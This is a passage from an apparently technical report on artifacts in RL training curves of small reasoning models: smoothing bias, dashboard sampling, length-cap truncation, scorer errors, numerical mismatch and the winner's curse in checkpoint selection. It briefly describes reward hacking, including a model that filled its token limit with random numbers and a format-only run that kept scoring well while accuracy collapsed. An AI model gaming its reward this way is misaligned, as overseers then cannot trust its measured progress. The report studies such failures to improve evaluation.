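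### The first points of a curve

A poor starting value for the average can create a false rise at the beginning of a run. If the average starts at zero, *a* is 0.1 and the format reward is constant at 0.6, the smoothed value is 0.06 at the first step, 0.11 at the second and 0.39 at the tenth. The usual correction is to divide each smoothed value by 1 − (1 − *a*)ⁿ, where *n* is the number of points so far. The first value then becomes 0.06/0.1 = 0.6.

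TensorBoard once started the smoothed line at the first raw value, which gave that value too much weight. The bug report *Tensorboard smoothing is biased to initial values* (alexirpan, 2017) showed that at a setting of 0.95, the first point counts 19 times as much as the second in every later average. At 0.9 it counts 9 times as much, and after ten more steps it still has 35% of the weight. If the true format reward were 0.6 throughout but the first batch scored 0.3, the line would climb from 0.3 to about 0.5 over those ten steps, and a reader could mistake this for fast early learning. A TensorBoard developer closed the report in 2018, believing that a later change had fixed the problem.

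W&B also applies a correction, which removes the bias but not the noise, because there are few values to average at the start. The first plotted value is the first raw value, and the second is close to the average of the first two raw values. The start of a corrected curve is therefore much noisier than the rest, and a dip or peak there is less reliable.

### What dashboards leave out

A run can have thousands of logged points, more than a small chart can show. According to W&B's *Point aggregation*, the default method divides the horizontal axis into buckets and draws the line through the last value in each one. It also calculates each bucket's minimum and maximum, but the chart shows them only if the user turns on shading. Suppose a chart has room for 350 points and the run has 3,500 steps, about as many as the OpenR1 run. Each bucket then covers ten steps, and the unsmoothed line shows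 only the last, so a one-step spike has a one-in-ten chance of appearing. If it does appear, it looks wider than it was, because straight lines join it to points ten steps away. Zooming in makes the buckets smaller, so spikes can appear or change shape.

An earlier version of the *Point aggregation* page listed the average of each bucket where the current one lists the last value. Averaging ten independent values reduces the noise to 32% of its original level, while taking only the last value doesn't reduce it. Two screenshots of the same log taken in different years may therefore differ in how noisy they look.

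Random sampling, the alternative to buckets, keeps 1,500 points. It keeps every point in a run of 875 steps. In a run of 3,500 steps it drops 57% of them, so a one-step spike will usually be missing. The sample also changes, so two people who open the same chart may see different lines. TensorBoard uses reservoir sampling, which keeps a random subset of fixed size as the data comes in. Users can increase the size of that subset with a command-line option.

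Dropping points distorts the curve more when the software smooths afterwards, because the EMA ignores the number of steps between points. If only every tenth step remains, an average with *a* = 0.1 lags by 90 training steps instead of 9 and needs 220 steps to show 90% of a jump. In the 2024 bug report *Discretization and smoothing*, ivanstepanovftw complained that TensorBoard smooths long and short runs differently at the same setting for this reason. W&B usually applies ordinary EMA smoothing to the full history before bucketing, but it smooths after bucketing in some cases, such as when the user groups several runs, plots a formula or puts time on the horizontal axis.

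ivanstepanovftw proposed a time-weighted EMA, which accounts for the distance between points. W&B uses such an average by default, but its version adjusts the smoothing to the width of the chart. The code takes the square root of the slider value and raises it to a power proportional to the distance between two points, measured as a fraction of the horizontal axis. The sample code leaves out the constant of proportionality. If it is 1,000, a slider value of 0.9 produces a lag of about 18 steps on a chart that covers 1,000 steps, and about 94 steps on one that covers 5,000. On a chart of only 100 steps, the lag is between one and two steps. A turning point can therefore move along the axis when a user zooms in, even though the slider stays where it was.

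Wang and colleagues avoided most of these problems by plotting the data themselves with a stated smoothing factor. Anyone who repeats the analysis still has to avoid downloading a sampled version of the log. W&B recommends its `scan_history` function for retrieving every logged value.

### Averaging between logged steps

Training software can average data before it reaches a dashboard. In *grpo_trainer.py*, from Hugging Face's TRL library, the code adds each metric to a list after every batch. When it writes to the log, it records the list's average and empties the list. This changes nothing if the software logs at every step, but a quick-start example in an older version of Hugging Face's documentation logs every ten steps.

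Suppose the format reward is 0.2 up to step 404 and 0.8 from step 405 on, and the log records the average of every ten steps. The log shows 0.2 at step 400, 0.56 at step 410 (the average of four low values and six high ones), and 0.8 at step 420. The sudden jump now looks like a climb over two logging intervals, and the log no longer shows the exact step where it happened. Averaging also shrinks a one-step spike to a tenth of its height, and an EMA that gives each new logged point a weight of 0.1 would then shrink it to a hundredth.

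The code also averages maximum and minimum values over each logging interval, so the "maximum completion length" in a log with ten-step intervals is the average of ten batch maxima. In the long-cap Tina run, a logged maximum above 4,608 tokens would still mean that the engine limit had been raised, but a lower one would not rule that out.

The code also leaves out batches for which a reward function returned no scores, so one empty batch doesn't spoil the average. A point in the log may then average fewer batches than its neighbors and be noisier.

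The same kind of averaging could affect the Tina curves. We could determine the size of the lag from the spacing of the step numbers in Wang and colleagues' public log. The nine-step lag holds if the log has one point per step, but with one point per ten steps the lag would be about 90 steps, enough to make a turning point appear after a checkpoint that it actually preceded.

### How far smoothing can explain the Tina turn

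If the log has one point per step, smoothing at *a* = 0.1 can move a turning point by roughly 1 to 20 steps. The Open-RS3 plots cover about 1,250 steps, so a shift of 9 steps, for example, is less than 1% of their width. It is also small compared with the 50 steps between tested checkpoints.

The shift is consistently toward later steps, which slightly favors the claim that the best checkpoint comes just before the turn. The best Open-RS3 checkpoint is at step 500. If the format reward really peaked at step 495 and then fell as fast as it had risen, the smoothed line would peak at step 501. The checkpoint would then seem to come just before the turn when it had come just after. This hardly matters for such a loosely worded claim, but it would matter for a stopping rule.

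Short waves are a more serious concern, because chance alone can produce a bump of 10 or 20 steps on a smoothed line, and a reader looking for a peak near the best checkpoint will usually find one. But noise cannot keep a smoothed curve high or low for hundreds of steps, since a raw value from 100 steps ago has less than 0.003% of the newest value's weight. If the format reward falls and stays low for 300 steps, the raw rewards must have fallen too. The EMA didn't cause that drop, though the length cap or a scoring rule might have.

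Smoothing is also unlikely to make a real change look sharper than it was. Each smoothed point is a weighted average of past values, so the smoothed line can never rise or fall more in one step than the raw data does in its steepest step, and any real bend becomes rounder. The sharp turns that Wang and colleagues describe are therefore some evidence in their favor, if the turns are much larger than the noise.

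Their other observation, that accuracy has no matching turn, is easier to doubt. If smoothed accuracy fluctuates by 2 to 4 points, a real change of 3 points at the turning point would be almost impossible to see by eye. The format reward can move by several times that amount, so its bend is easy to see. This difference in visibility could explain part of the apparent separation between format and accuracy.

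### A change-point test on the raw values

A change-point test checks whether a series shifted at some unknown step and whether the shift is larger than chance would produce. One of the simplest such tests uses cumulative sums, which E. S. Page introduced for quality control in *Continuous Inspection Schemes* (1954). For example, if the raw format rewards of eight batches have a mean of 0.5, the test subtracts 0.5 from each reward and keeps a running total.

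| Batch | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format reward | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Difference from the mean | −0.2 | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.2 | +0.2 | +0.1 | +0.3 | +0.2 |
| Running total | −0.2 | −0.3 | −0.6 | −0.8 | −0.6 | −0.5 | −0.2 | 0 |

The running total is farthest from zero after batch 4, at −0.8, so the best estimate is that the change came between batches 4 and 5. If nothing changed, the eight values were equally likely to come in any order. There are 70 ways to choose which four positions the low values occupy, and the total reaches 0.8 or −0.8 in only two of them, when the low values all come first or all come last. The probability of a result this extreme is 2/70, or about 3%. This figure accounts for searching every possible position for the change, which a person placing a dashed line by eye can't correct for.

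With longer series, a computer shuffles the values a few thousand times and counts how often the largest total is at least as large as in the original order. The test must use raw values because smoothed values are correlated. At *a* = 0.1, the average of a long stretch of smoothed values varies about 4.4 times as much as it would if they were independent, so a test on them would find "changes" in pure noise most of the time.

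A low probability can come from a steady climb as well as a sudden jump. The series 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 rises evenly, yet its largest running total is also −0.8 after the fourth value, with the same probability of 3%. Telling the two apart requires fitting both and comparing the errors. For the series in the table, two flat levels leave a sum of squared errors of 0.04 and a straight line leaves 0.12, so the jump fits better. For the evenly rising series, the line leaves no error and the two levels leave 0.10.

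The Tina turn is a change of direction, so the most suitable test compares one smooth trend with two straight lines that meet at an unknown step. Fitting these separately to the raw format reward and completion length of each run would estimate the step at which each one turns, with a margin of error, and show whether the two turns coincide. The same fit on accuracy would replace "no clear bend" with a number. With 100 raw values on each side of the turn, the difference between the two accuracy averages has a standard error of about 1.3 to 2.5 points. A drop of 5 points would probably be detectable, but the absence of a visible bend could not rule out a drop of 1 point.

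## Scoring rules, length caps and changed settings that produce jumps

A change-point test on raw values can detect a shift in a curve, but the cause may be the length cap, the scoring rule or a setting that someone changed during the run. The length cap is an obvious possible cause in small reasoning models, because their answers are long and the caps are often low.

### Answers that run into the length cap

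Open R1's format reward originally required both think tags and answer tags, as lewtun explains. In the same discussion, a team member suggested a replacement rule for DeepSeek's distilled models that drops the answer tags. The replacement code adds the missing opening think tag and looks for a closing think tag at the end of a line. An answer cut off during its reasoning fails both rules, but one cut off after the reasoning and before the closing answer tag fails the original rule and passes the replacement. The replacement also gives zero if the solution starts on the same line as the closing think tag, so a single line break can decide the whole format reward.

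To see how a length cap affects the curves, suppose the cap is 3,584 tokens, as in the Tina runs, and answer lengths have a standard deviation of 600 tokens. Suppose also that every finished answer has the right tags, that 60% of finished answers are correct, and that only the average length changes.

| Average length without a cap | Logged average length | Truncated | Format reward | Accuracy reward |
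|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,700 | 2,681 | 7% | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| 3,000 | 2,947 | 17% | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| 3,300 | 3,176 | 32% | 0.68 | 0.41 |
| 3,600 | 3,353 | 51% | 0.49 | 0.29 |

These figures assume a normal distribution. Each extra 300 tokens lowers the format reward by more than the last 300 did and raises the logged length by less. In the log, length would level off while both rewards fell faster and faster, even though the model still formats and solves problems as well as before when the length cap leaves it enough room.

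In this example, accuracy falls in proportion to format, unlike in the Tina logs. But long answers often come from hard questions, and many would have been wrong even without the cap. If a fifth of the newly truncated answers would have been correct, the move from 3,000 to 3,300 tokens lowers format by 15 points and accuracy by 3. Noise in a smoothed Tina curve could hide a 3-point drop. Truncation can therefore bend the format curve clearly without visibly bending the accuracy curve, provided that format falls while answers get longer.

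A simple check is to divide the format reward by the share of answers that ended on their own, which can be calculated from the truncated share that the training software logs. This ratio is 1.0 in every row of the table. If it stays level through a turning point, the length cap accounts for the drop in format reward. If it falls, the model has started to leave tags out of answers it finishes.

Truncation was probably common in at least one Tina run. According to *FastCuRL* (2025), a paper on training with staged length limits, the public logs of the original DeepScaleR project show about 42% of answers hitting the limit when it was roughly 8,000 tokens. The Tina run on the DeepScaleR questions started from the same model with a limit less than half as long, so its truncated share was probably higher at the start. The Tina ablation with a 10,000-token cap would be the natural counter-evidence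 if the engine's own limit did not override that cap.

A length cap also changes what the model learns. Suppose three answers to a question are complete and correct and each earn a total reward of 3, while the software truncates a fourth, which gets 0. The advantages are +0.58 for each complete answer and −1.73 for the truncated one, so the update also discourages any sound reasoning in the truncated answer. Once truncation becomes common, this pressure can make answers that had been getting longer start to get shorter, without any new problem-solving ability. That would be a format shift under this report's definitions, caused by the cap.

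Developers have tried to soften the effect. Hugging Face's library includes a penalty that grows gradually as an answer nears the cap. With a cap of 3,584 tokens and a penalty zone of 512, an answer of 3,072 tokens loses nothing, one of 3,328 loses 0.5, and one beyond the cap loses 1. Developers can also mask truncated answers, which means leaving them out of the update. This removes the unfair penalty, but also gives the model less reason to finish within the cap. In the model card *DeepCoder 1.5B Preview*, the DeepScaleR team credits masking with letting a model trained at 32K tokens work at 64K. According to *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1*, the Skywork-OR1 project tested masking and found no better scaling in the later stages of training.

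In an extreme case, the cap can stop learning. *A brief example of reward hacking in GRPO* describes an attempt to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to write summaries of 20 characters. The model instead filled its 256-token limit with random numbers. All eight answers to each prompt then earned the same reward, so every advantage became zero, and the reward curve went flat before training had covered 1% of the data. The curve was flat because the model had collapsed, although a flat curve usually suggests that a model has learned what it can.

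### What the scorer counts as correct

In June 2026, one experimenter trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on 100 grade-school mathematics questions and tested it on 50 questions every 20 steps. When the reward depended only on format, the share of correctly formatted answers rose from 0.438 to about 0.97 in the first 20 steps and later reached 1.000. Accuracy, judged by the last number in each answer, fell from 0.228 to 0.060 over the same 20 steps and ended at 0.025. The reward curve therefore showed a fast, clean rise while the model lost most of its accuracy. The experiment used only one seed, but the drop in accuracy is far larger than the noise in the later measurements.

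The same experimenter compared three rules for reading an answer. The lenient rule accepts the correct number anywhere in the text, the last-number rule reads only the final number, and the strict rule reads only the text between answer tags. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged what the model's final answer really was in 500 completions. On a separate 50, it agreed with the experimenter's own labels 48 times. Precision is the share of accepted answers that were really correct, recall is the share of correct answers that the rule accepted, and F1 combines the two.

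| Rule | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last number | 0.962 | 0.914 | 0.938 |
| Lenient | 0.703 | 0.964 | 0.813 |
| Strict tag | 0.957 | 0.314 | 0.473 |

The strict rule missed more than two-thirds of the correct answers, mostly because they had no tags. In the run that used this rule as its reward, strict accuracy rose from 0.100 to 0.270 and the share of well-formatted answers from 0.417 to 0.890. If accuracy among well-formatted answers had stayed at its initial 24%, the improvement in formatting alone would have raised strict accuracy to 0.213. Better formatting could therefore account for about two-thirds of the apparent gain in accuracy.

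Which run looked best depended on the test. The sampled scores below use the last-number rule, and the greedy scores use the judge.

| Reward used in training | Sampled accuracy | Greedy accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 0.265 | 0.460 |
| Lenient | 0.343 | 0.460 |
| Last number | 0.325 | 0.320 |
| Strict tag | 0.282 | 0.480 |

The model trained with the strict rule ranks last among the three trained models under sampling and first under greedy decoding. The model trained with the last-number rule scores higher than the untrained one in the first column and lower in the second. The columns differ in scorer as well as decoding, but the untrained model also scored about 0.44 under greedy decoding with the last-number rule, so decoding accounts for most of the untrained model's difference between columns. The ranking is weak evidence because there are only 50 questions, so each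 answer counts for 2 percentage points, and the fall from 0.460 to 0.320 is only about 1.4 standard errors if the two tests are treated as independent.

Hou's experiments on a 1-billion-parameter model are larger and separate the effect of the prompt from that of the scorer. With a prompt that described the required tags but gave no examples, the untrained model produced the tags in 62.6% of its answers but was correct in only 0.08%. Many of the well-formatted answers were nonsense, such as a repetition of the question. With three worked examples in the prompt, the same untrained model was correct in 18.27%. Switching from the first prompt to the second between checkpoints would therefore raise measured accuracy by about 18 points even if training had changed nothing.

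The prompt also determines whether training can start. At a success rate of 0.08%, all eight answers in a group are wrong 99.4% of the time, which gives the model nothing to learn from. At 18.27%, about 80% of groups contain both right and wrong answers.

Hou then degraded the scorer used in training and tested each model with the exact scorer. Training with the exact scorer raised accuracy from 18.3% to 44.4% in 80 steps. When Hou reversed 10% of the verdicts at random, the two seeds still reached 42.1% and 45.9%. When the scorer checked only the layout, they reached 26.0% and 22.5%, although the format rate was 97%. Random errors partly cancel over a batch of 256 answers, but a layout-only scorer makes the same errors every time, so training reinforces them.

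Random errors in the verdicts make a real improvement look smaller. If 10% of verdicts are reversed, the logged accuracy is 0.8 times the true accuracy plus 10 points, so a true rise from 18% to 44% appears as a rise from about 25% to 45%. Random errors wouldn't produce a sudden jump unless the error rate changed during the run.

A held-out test won't reveal a scoring error if it uses the same faulty scorer. Hou at first reused the training reward for validation, so the "accuracy" shown for the layout-only runs, near 100% at all 80 steps, was actually the format rate. Mixing decoding methods can also mislead. From the sampled score at the start of Hou's standard run to the greedy score at the end, the rise is 31 points, which is larger than the rise under either method alone.

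### Settings that change during the run

Luo, Tan and colleagues trained DeepScaleR from the same 1.5-billion-parameter starting point as the Tina models. They estimated that directly replicating DeepSeek's experiments would take at least 70,000 GPU-hours even at this size. Because long answers take more compute to generate, they started with a short length limit, raised it at steps 1,040 and 1,520, and finished in 3,800 GPU-hours.

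The model card *DeepScaleR 1.5B Preview* reports that accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 22.9% to 33% with an 8K length limit and ended at 43% with a 24K limit. It gives two conflicting figures for the end of the 16K stage, 43% and 38%. The later *DeepCoder 1.5B Preview* gives the sequence as 33%, 38% and 43%, so 38% is almost certainly right.

The same card lists the untrained model at 28.8% in its main results, about 6 points above the 22.9% at which the 8K stage begins, probably because the tests used different length limits. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports 22.6% for the same weights at 8K and 29.9% at 32K. Someone who tested the first checkpoint at 8K and the next at 32K would therefore record a 7-point gain even if the model had not changed.

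Raising the length limit can produce a similar jump in the training log. DeepScaleR's reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong or badly formatted one, so most truncated answers score 0. If 10% of answers hit the old limit and half of those reach a correct answer under the new one, the mean reward rises by 0.05 in the next batch, before the model has changed. Gradual gains over the following hundred steps are different, because the model can now learn from long solutions that used to score 0. The raw values before and after step 1,040 could help separate the two effects.

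The developers changed another setting at the same step as the length limit, so the limit's effect is not completely isolated. The number of answers per question doubled from 8 to 16, and the batch grew from 1,024 answers to 2,048. A larger group of answers is more likely to contain at least one success on a hard question, so fewer questions drop out of the update. Faster improvement after step 1,040 could therefore come from the new length limit or from the larger groups.

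The best-known jump of this kind occurred in the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a much larger model. *DeepSeek-R1* reports a cap of 32,768 tokens up to step 8,200 and 65,536 afterward, and attributes a "significant jump" in performance and response length to the change. Training ended at step 10,400. The paper later describes the growth in thinking time as "driven solely by intrinsic adaptation rather than external modifications." That can't be right for the jump, though it may be fair for the long climb before step 8,200.

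The cap also complicates the paper's "aha moment", a sudden increase in the model's use of the word "wait" while reconsidering its work. The word was almost absent early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. DeepSeek-AI takes this as a sign that the model learns particular forms of reflection at particular stages. But the cap doubled at about the same time, and longer answers contain more of almost every word. Counting "wait" per thousand tokens would correct for answer length. If that rate had already risen between step 8,000 and the cap change at step 8,200, the new cap could not have started the rise.

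The jump in performance is harder to classify. DeepSeek-AI's general evaluation settings allow 32,768 tokens per answer. If the same limit applied to all the checkpoints tested during training, the higher score at step 8,200 reflects a change in the model. If the test limit rose with the training cap, part of the gain could be the same measurement effect as in the DeepScaleR example.

### When the generating and training software disagree

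Some collapses start with a numerical fault. To save time, most training systems use one program, such as vLLM, to generate answers and another to compute the updates. Both load the same weights, but they do the arithmetic in different orders and round differently. As a result, they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token, while the basic algorithm assumes the probabilities are identical. When this mismatch causes a collapse, the model really does get worse, so the fall in the curve isn't strictly an artifact, even though the reward and the data didn't cause it.

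Qi and colleagues trace the disagreement between the two programs' probabilities mainly to BF16, the 16-bit number format that most developers use for training. The next number above 1 that BF16 can represent is 1.0078, while in FP16, an older format, it is 1.00098. Rounding errors accumulate through the network and over thousands of tokens. They barely affect test scores (the Tina starting model scored 29.9% in BF16 and 30.9% in FP16), but training depends on comparing the two sets of probabilities. Qi and colleagues found that training was more stable with FP16 across several algorithms and model families, including in a run with LoRA.

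*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) provides the most direct test of cause by comparing vLLM with VeXact, a generation engine whose probabilities match the trainer's bit for bit. With VeXact, the training reward of Qwen3-1.7B under GRPO stayed near 0.93. With vLLM and the usual way of computing the old probabilities, the reward fell from 0.87 to about 0.40 over the first 650 steps and partly recovered. It dropped again after about step 1,610 and was close to zero after step 1,665. Training with VeXact also remained stable with two other seeds and with a small Llama model.

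The average disagreement in these runs was small, but for a few tokens the log-probabilities differed by nearly 1, meaning one program assigned the token about 2.7 times the probability that the other did. *LongCat-Next* (2026), a report on a model for text and other media, describes larger gaps. Its developers often traced a collapse to a few tokens, or even one, with a probability above 0.4 in the generating program and as low as 0.01 in the trainer. The typical difference for the other tokens in the same answer was about 0.001, so a batch average would hide such a token almost completely.

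The same numerical error matters more for tokens about which the model is unsure. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, derive the ratio between the trainer's probability *p* and the generator's probability:

ratio = *p* + (1 − *p*)·exp(ε)

Here ε is the difference between the two programs' log-odds for the token. If exp(ε) is 1.5, the ratio is 1.25 for a token with *p* = 0.5 but only 1.005 for one with *p* = 0.99. Yu and colleagues found that ε stays close to zero in dense models, which use all their weights for every token, but has a long tail of large values in mixture-of-experts models, where a rounding difference can send a token through different parts of the network. The small models in this report are mostly dense, which should make collapse less likely, although the 1.7-billion-parameter model that collapsed with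 vLLM is also dense.

A mismatch can also prevent learning from the start. In *Defeating the trainer-generator precision mismatch in TRL*, Dirhoussi, Gallouédec and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-0.6B the trivial task of ending its answer immediately. The model failed to learn it when the trainer used 32-bit precision, the generator used BF16 and the learning rate was one millionth. It succeeded when the trainer and generator both computed in BF16 from 32-bit weights, when both used 32-bit precision, or when the learning rate was ten times higher.

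Their explanation is "phantom clipping." GRPO's clipping rule stops reinforcing a token in a good answer once its probability has risen by more than 20% since the answer was generated. A rounding difference of 0.19 in log-probability is enough to exceed that limit, so the rule can block an update to a token whose probability hasn't really changed. A different explanation is needed for the run in which both programs used BF16 and the weights themselves were stored in BF16, which also failed at the low learning rate. Their arithmetic suggests that rounding erased the updates in that run, since an update of one millionth to a weight of 1 disappears in BF16.

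Mismatch can grow during a run, which may explain why some collapses come late. *Beyond Precision* (2026) attributes it to optimization as well as rounding, and reports that repeatedly halving the learning rate keeps it at a safe level. The Tina schedule ends with the learning rate still at about half its peak, so mismatch is worth checking as a cause of the late decline in the DeepScaleR run. It fits less well with a change in format and length while accuracy drifts gradually, because the reward for correct answers falls in the documented collapses.

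A check would have to compare the two programs' probabilities token by token. In the vLLM run whose reward eventually fell to zero, the usual averages of how far the model had moved from its previous version stayed nearly flat for the first 700 steps, even though the reward was already falling. The distortion was visible earlier when the researchers separated tokens in above-average answers from those in below-average ones, because the errors pushed the two groups' contributions to the update in different directions.

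## Choosing the best checkpoint and what it does to reported scores

A training run produces a series of checkpoints, and developers usually report the scores of only one. Wang and colleagues tested most Tina checkpoints once on each of six benchmarks and reported the one with the highest average. Their claim that accuracy peaks near the turning point rests on these single test runs. Every score includes some luck, and the highest-scoring checkpoint is likely to have had better luck than most.

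### Why the highest of many scores is too high

Suppose 17 checkpoints all have a true accuracy of 46%, and a test measures each one with a random error whose standard deviation is 2 points. The highest of the 17 scores will on average be 1.79 standard deviations above the truth, or about 49.6%. A second test of that checkpoint would give 46% on average. Statisticians call this selection bias, or the winner's curse. It grows with the noise and with the number of candidates. The expected excess is 1.03 standard deviations for 4 checkpoints, 1.35 for 7 and 1.54 for 10.

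To avoid an inflated score, developers can score the chosen checkpoint on questions that weren't used to choose it. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, apply this to prompt search, where developers try many prompts and keep the best. They repeatedly split the questions into one part for ranking the prompts and another for scoring the selected one, then average the scores over the splits.

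Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, measured how much choosing the best checkpoint inflates its score. For each of 75 completed training runs, they picked the checkpoint that was most accurate on half of the test questions and compared it with the last checkpoint. The chosen checkpoint scored 1.33 points higher on the half used to pick it and 0.05 points higher on the other half. These runs used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given answers, so the size of the effect may differ under reinforcement learning.

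Small selection sets make the bias much worse. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) examines systems that repeatedly try new instructions and keep those that score well. With the smallest selection sets, the reported gain was 10.8 points too high on average.

*Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) compares three reporting rules across 24 reinforcement-learning configurations: one best checkpoint per run, a separate best checkpoint for each benchmark, and a checkpoint at a fixed training budget. Choosing separately for each benchmark raised scores by an average of 0.52 points over the single best checkpoint. The gain over the fixed-budget checkpoint was 1.98 points for existing methods and 1.71 for the paper's own. Some of this second gain may be real, since a run can improve and then decline. The paper also notes that most work in this area does not state how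 checkpoints were chosen.

### How much of the Tina peaks is noise

The highest published Tina score among the main runs is 50.60, from the Open-RS2 run at step 450. The checkpoints 50 steps before and after it scored 43.58 and 43.05. Wang and colleagues report a score for each checkpoint but no averages or spreads for whole runs, so the averages, spreads and expected peaks below are new calculations from their tables.

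The 17 Open-RS2 checkpoints have an average score of 46.0, with a standard deviation of 1.9. If scores varied only by chance around that average, with the same standard deviation, the highest of 17 would average about 49.4 and would reach 50.6 or more about one time in eight. If training were changing the model gradually, neighboring checkpoints would tend to have similar scores, but the correlation between neighbors in this run is about −0.5.

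The number of questions in each test gives a separate estimate of the noise. For a test with *n* questions and an accuracy of *p*, the standard error of one run is at most √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). The actual error is lower because questions that a model solves nearly every time or almost never add little noise. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, measured the actual error for the Tina starting model by repeating the tests with different random seeds.

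| Test | Questions | Average score, Open-RS2 run | Upper limit on noise | Measured across seeds, starting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 | 30 | 32.5% | 8.6 points | 4.8 points |
| AIME25 | 30 | 22.7% | 7.7 | 5.2 |
| AMC23 | 40 | 71.8% | 7.1 | 3.9 |
| MATH500 | 500 | 84.1% | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| GPQA | 198 | 35.2% | 3.4 | Not tested |
| Minerva | 272 | 29.6% | 2.8 | 1.0 |

Combining the upper limits gives a noise of 2.4 points for the six-test average. Using the measured values instead, with the upper limit only for GPQA, gives 1.5 points for the starting model and 1.9 for the original Open-RS2 model. The spread among Tina's Open-RS2 checkpoints is 1.9 points, so testing one unchanged model 17 times could produce nearly the same spread.

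The six-test average also gives a 30-question test as much weight as a 500-question one. The three competition tests, AIME24, AIME25 and AMC23, have 100 of the 1,070 questions but contribute about 90% of the noise variance, calculated from the upper limits. At step 450, the model solved about seven more of those 100 questions than its average over the run, which accounts for three-quarters of its lead.

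The other runs look similar. The table omits DeepScaleR, which had a real decline, and the LIMR variants with other settings.

| Run | Checkpoints | Average | Standard deviation | Published best | Best expected from noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS1 | 11 | 45.3 | 2.2 | 48.6 | 48.9 |
| Open-RS2 | 17 | 46.0 | 1.9 | 50.6 | 49.4 |
| Open-RS3 | 17 | 45.8 | 1.5 | 49.5 | 48.5 |
| Open-RS3, Dr. GRPO | 17 | 46.0 | 1.7 | 49.5 | 49.0 |
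| Open-RS3, long cap | 17 | 46.0 | 1.5 | 50.6 | 48.6 |
| Open-RS3, format-only | 17 | 46.2 | 1.9 | 50.6 | 49.7 |
| OpenR1 | 7 | 45.5 | 1.9 | 49.3 | 48.0 |
| OpenThoughts | 10 | 45.5 | 2.4 | 49.2 | 49.2 |
| II-Thought | 10 | 45.5 | 1.7 | 47.8 | 48.1 |
| STILL-3 | 7 | 45.0 | 1.8 | 48.2 | 47.4 |
| LIMR | 4 | 45.8 | 1.8 | 48.5 | 47.6 |

All eleven averages lie between 45.0 and 46.2, despite large differences in data and rewards. Wang and colleagues compare the best published scores and conclude that a small, good dataset can beat a much larger one, because the 7,000 Open-RS questions gave 50.60 and the 93,700 OpenR1 questions gave 49.26. But they tested 17 checkpoints in the first run and 7 in the second. With noise of 1.7 points, testing ten more checkpoints raises the expected best score by about 0.75 points, more than half of the difference. The same imbalance affects their plot in which Tina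 models with less training compute score higher, since they tested the most checkpoints in the shorter Open-RS runs.

The published peaks average 0.7 points higher than noise alone would produce, so the checkpoints may not be exactly equal. We can check this by choosing a checkpoint on some tests and scoring it on others, as Chang and colleagues did with halves. In the ten runs above with at least seven checkpoints, the checkpoint with the best average on AIME24, AIME25 and AMC23 led the rest of its run by 6.5 points on those tests. Most of that lead disappeared on MATH500, GPQA and Minerva, where the same checkpoints led by only 0.9 points, with a standard error of about 0.6. Real gains could be smaller on these tests, since MATH500 scores are already near 85% and GPQA covers science.

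The step 450 checkpoint of Open-RS2 is one of the better candidates for a real difference. It also has the run's highest scores on MATH500 (87.0) and Minerva (32.72), which luck on the competition tests would not affect. A standard correction moves a score toward the run's average, and moves it further when more of the spread in scores is noise. With this correction, the checkpoint's estimated true average is between 46 and 48, depending on the noise estimate. Ten more test runs of this checkpoint would narrow that range considerably, but Wang and colleagues repeated the tests only for the DeepScaleR checkpoints and the baseline models.

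### The starting model was better than its published score

A gain also depends on the score it starts from. Wang and colleagues list the starting model at 41.18, from a single run of each test. Over ten runs, its AIME24 score rose from 23.33 to 29.00, its AIME25 score from 16.67 to 21.67 and its AMC23 score from 62.50 to 71.50. Putting these three into the six-test average gives 44.5. (The repeated evaluation prints an average of 45.77, but that includes a seventh test, OlympiadBench, so it is not comparable with 41.18.)

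The best Open-RS2 checkpoint is 9.4 points above the single-run figure, but the average checkpoint is 1.5 points above the corrected figure, with a standard error of about 1 point. The training may have helped a little, but we can't tell from these scores. The true gain may be even smaller, because Hochlehnert and colleagues measured the starting model at 84.9% on MATH500, compared with 82.6% in Wang and colleagues' single run.

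The comparison with full-parameter models has the same flaw. Wang and colleagues gave each rival model one run per test but gave their own models up to 17 chances to score well. The original Open-RS2 model scored 41.60, 9 points below its Tina counterpart. With ten-run scores for the competition tests, it averages 44.8, about 1 point below the average Tina checkpoint. Wang and colleagues judge that repeating the tests changes scores by about 2% on average and leaves their conclusions intact, but this is hard to accept for their conclusions about the size of the gains.

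Their claim of low cost is better supported. At step 1,000, the DeepScaleR run averages 47.7 with the repeated scores, compared with 47.1 for the original DeepScaleR model, which took far more compute. The 47.7 still has some selection bias because its MATH500, GPQA and Minerva scores come from the single runs used to choose the checkpoint.

Selection also affects the ablation without an accuracy reward. Wang and colleagues report that the format-only run needed 850 steps to reach 50.56, while the original Open-RS3 run reached 49.45 in 500. They infer that learning is slower without the accuracy reward. Averaged over all checkpoints, the format-only run scores 46.2 and the original 45.8, a difference smaller than its standard error of 0.6. The format-only run shows some sign of late improvement. A straight line through its 17 scores rises by 3.6 points, and chance alone would produce a slope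 at least that steep, in either direction, only about 1.4% of the time. But neither run gives good evidence that removing the accuracy reward hurt the model.

### A decline that noise cannot explain

The DeepScaleR run shows a real change in the same kind of data. Wang and colleagues retested its ten checkpoints, running AIME24, AIME25 and AMC23 ten times each and adding OlympiadBench. The seven-test average fell from 48.27 at step 1,000 to 36.47 at step 2,500, then recovered to 44.40 at step 5,000, slightly below the starting model's 45.77 on the same tests.

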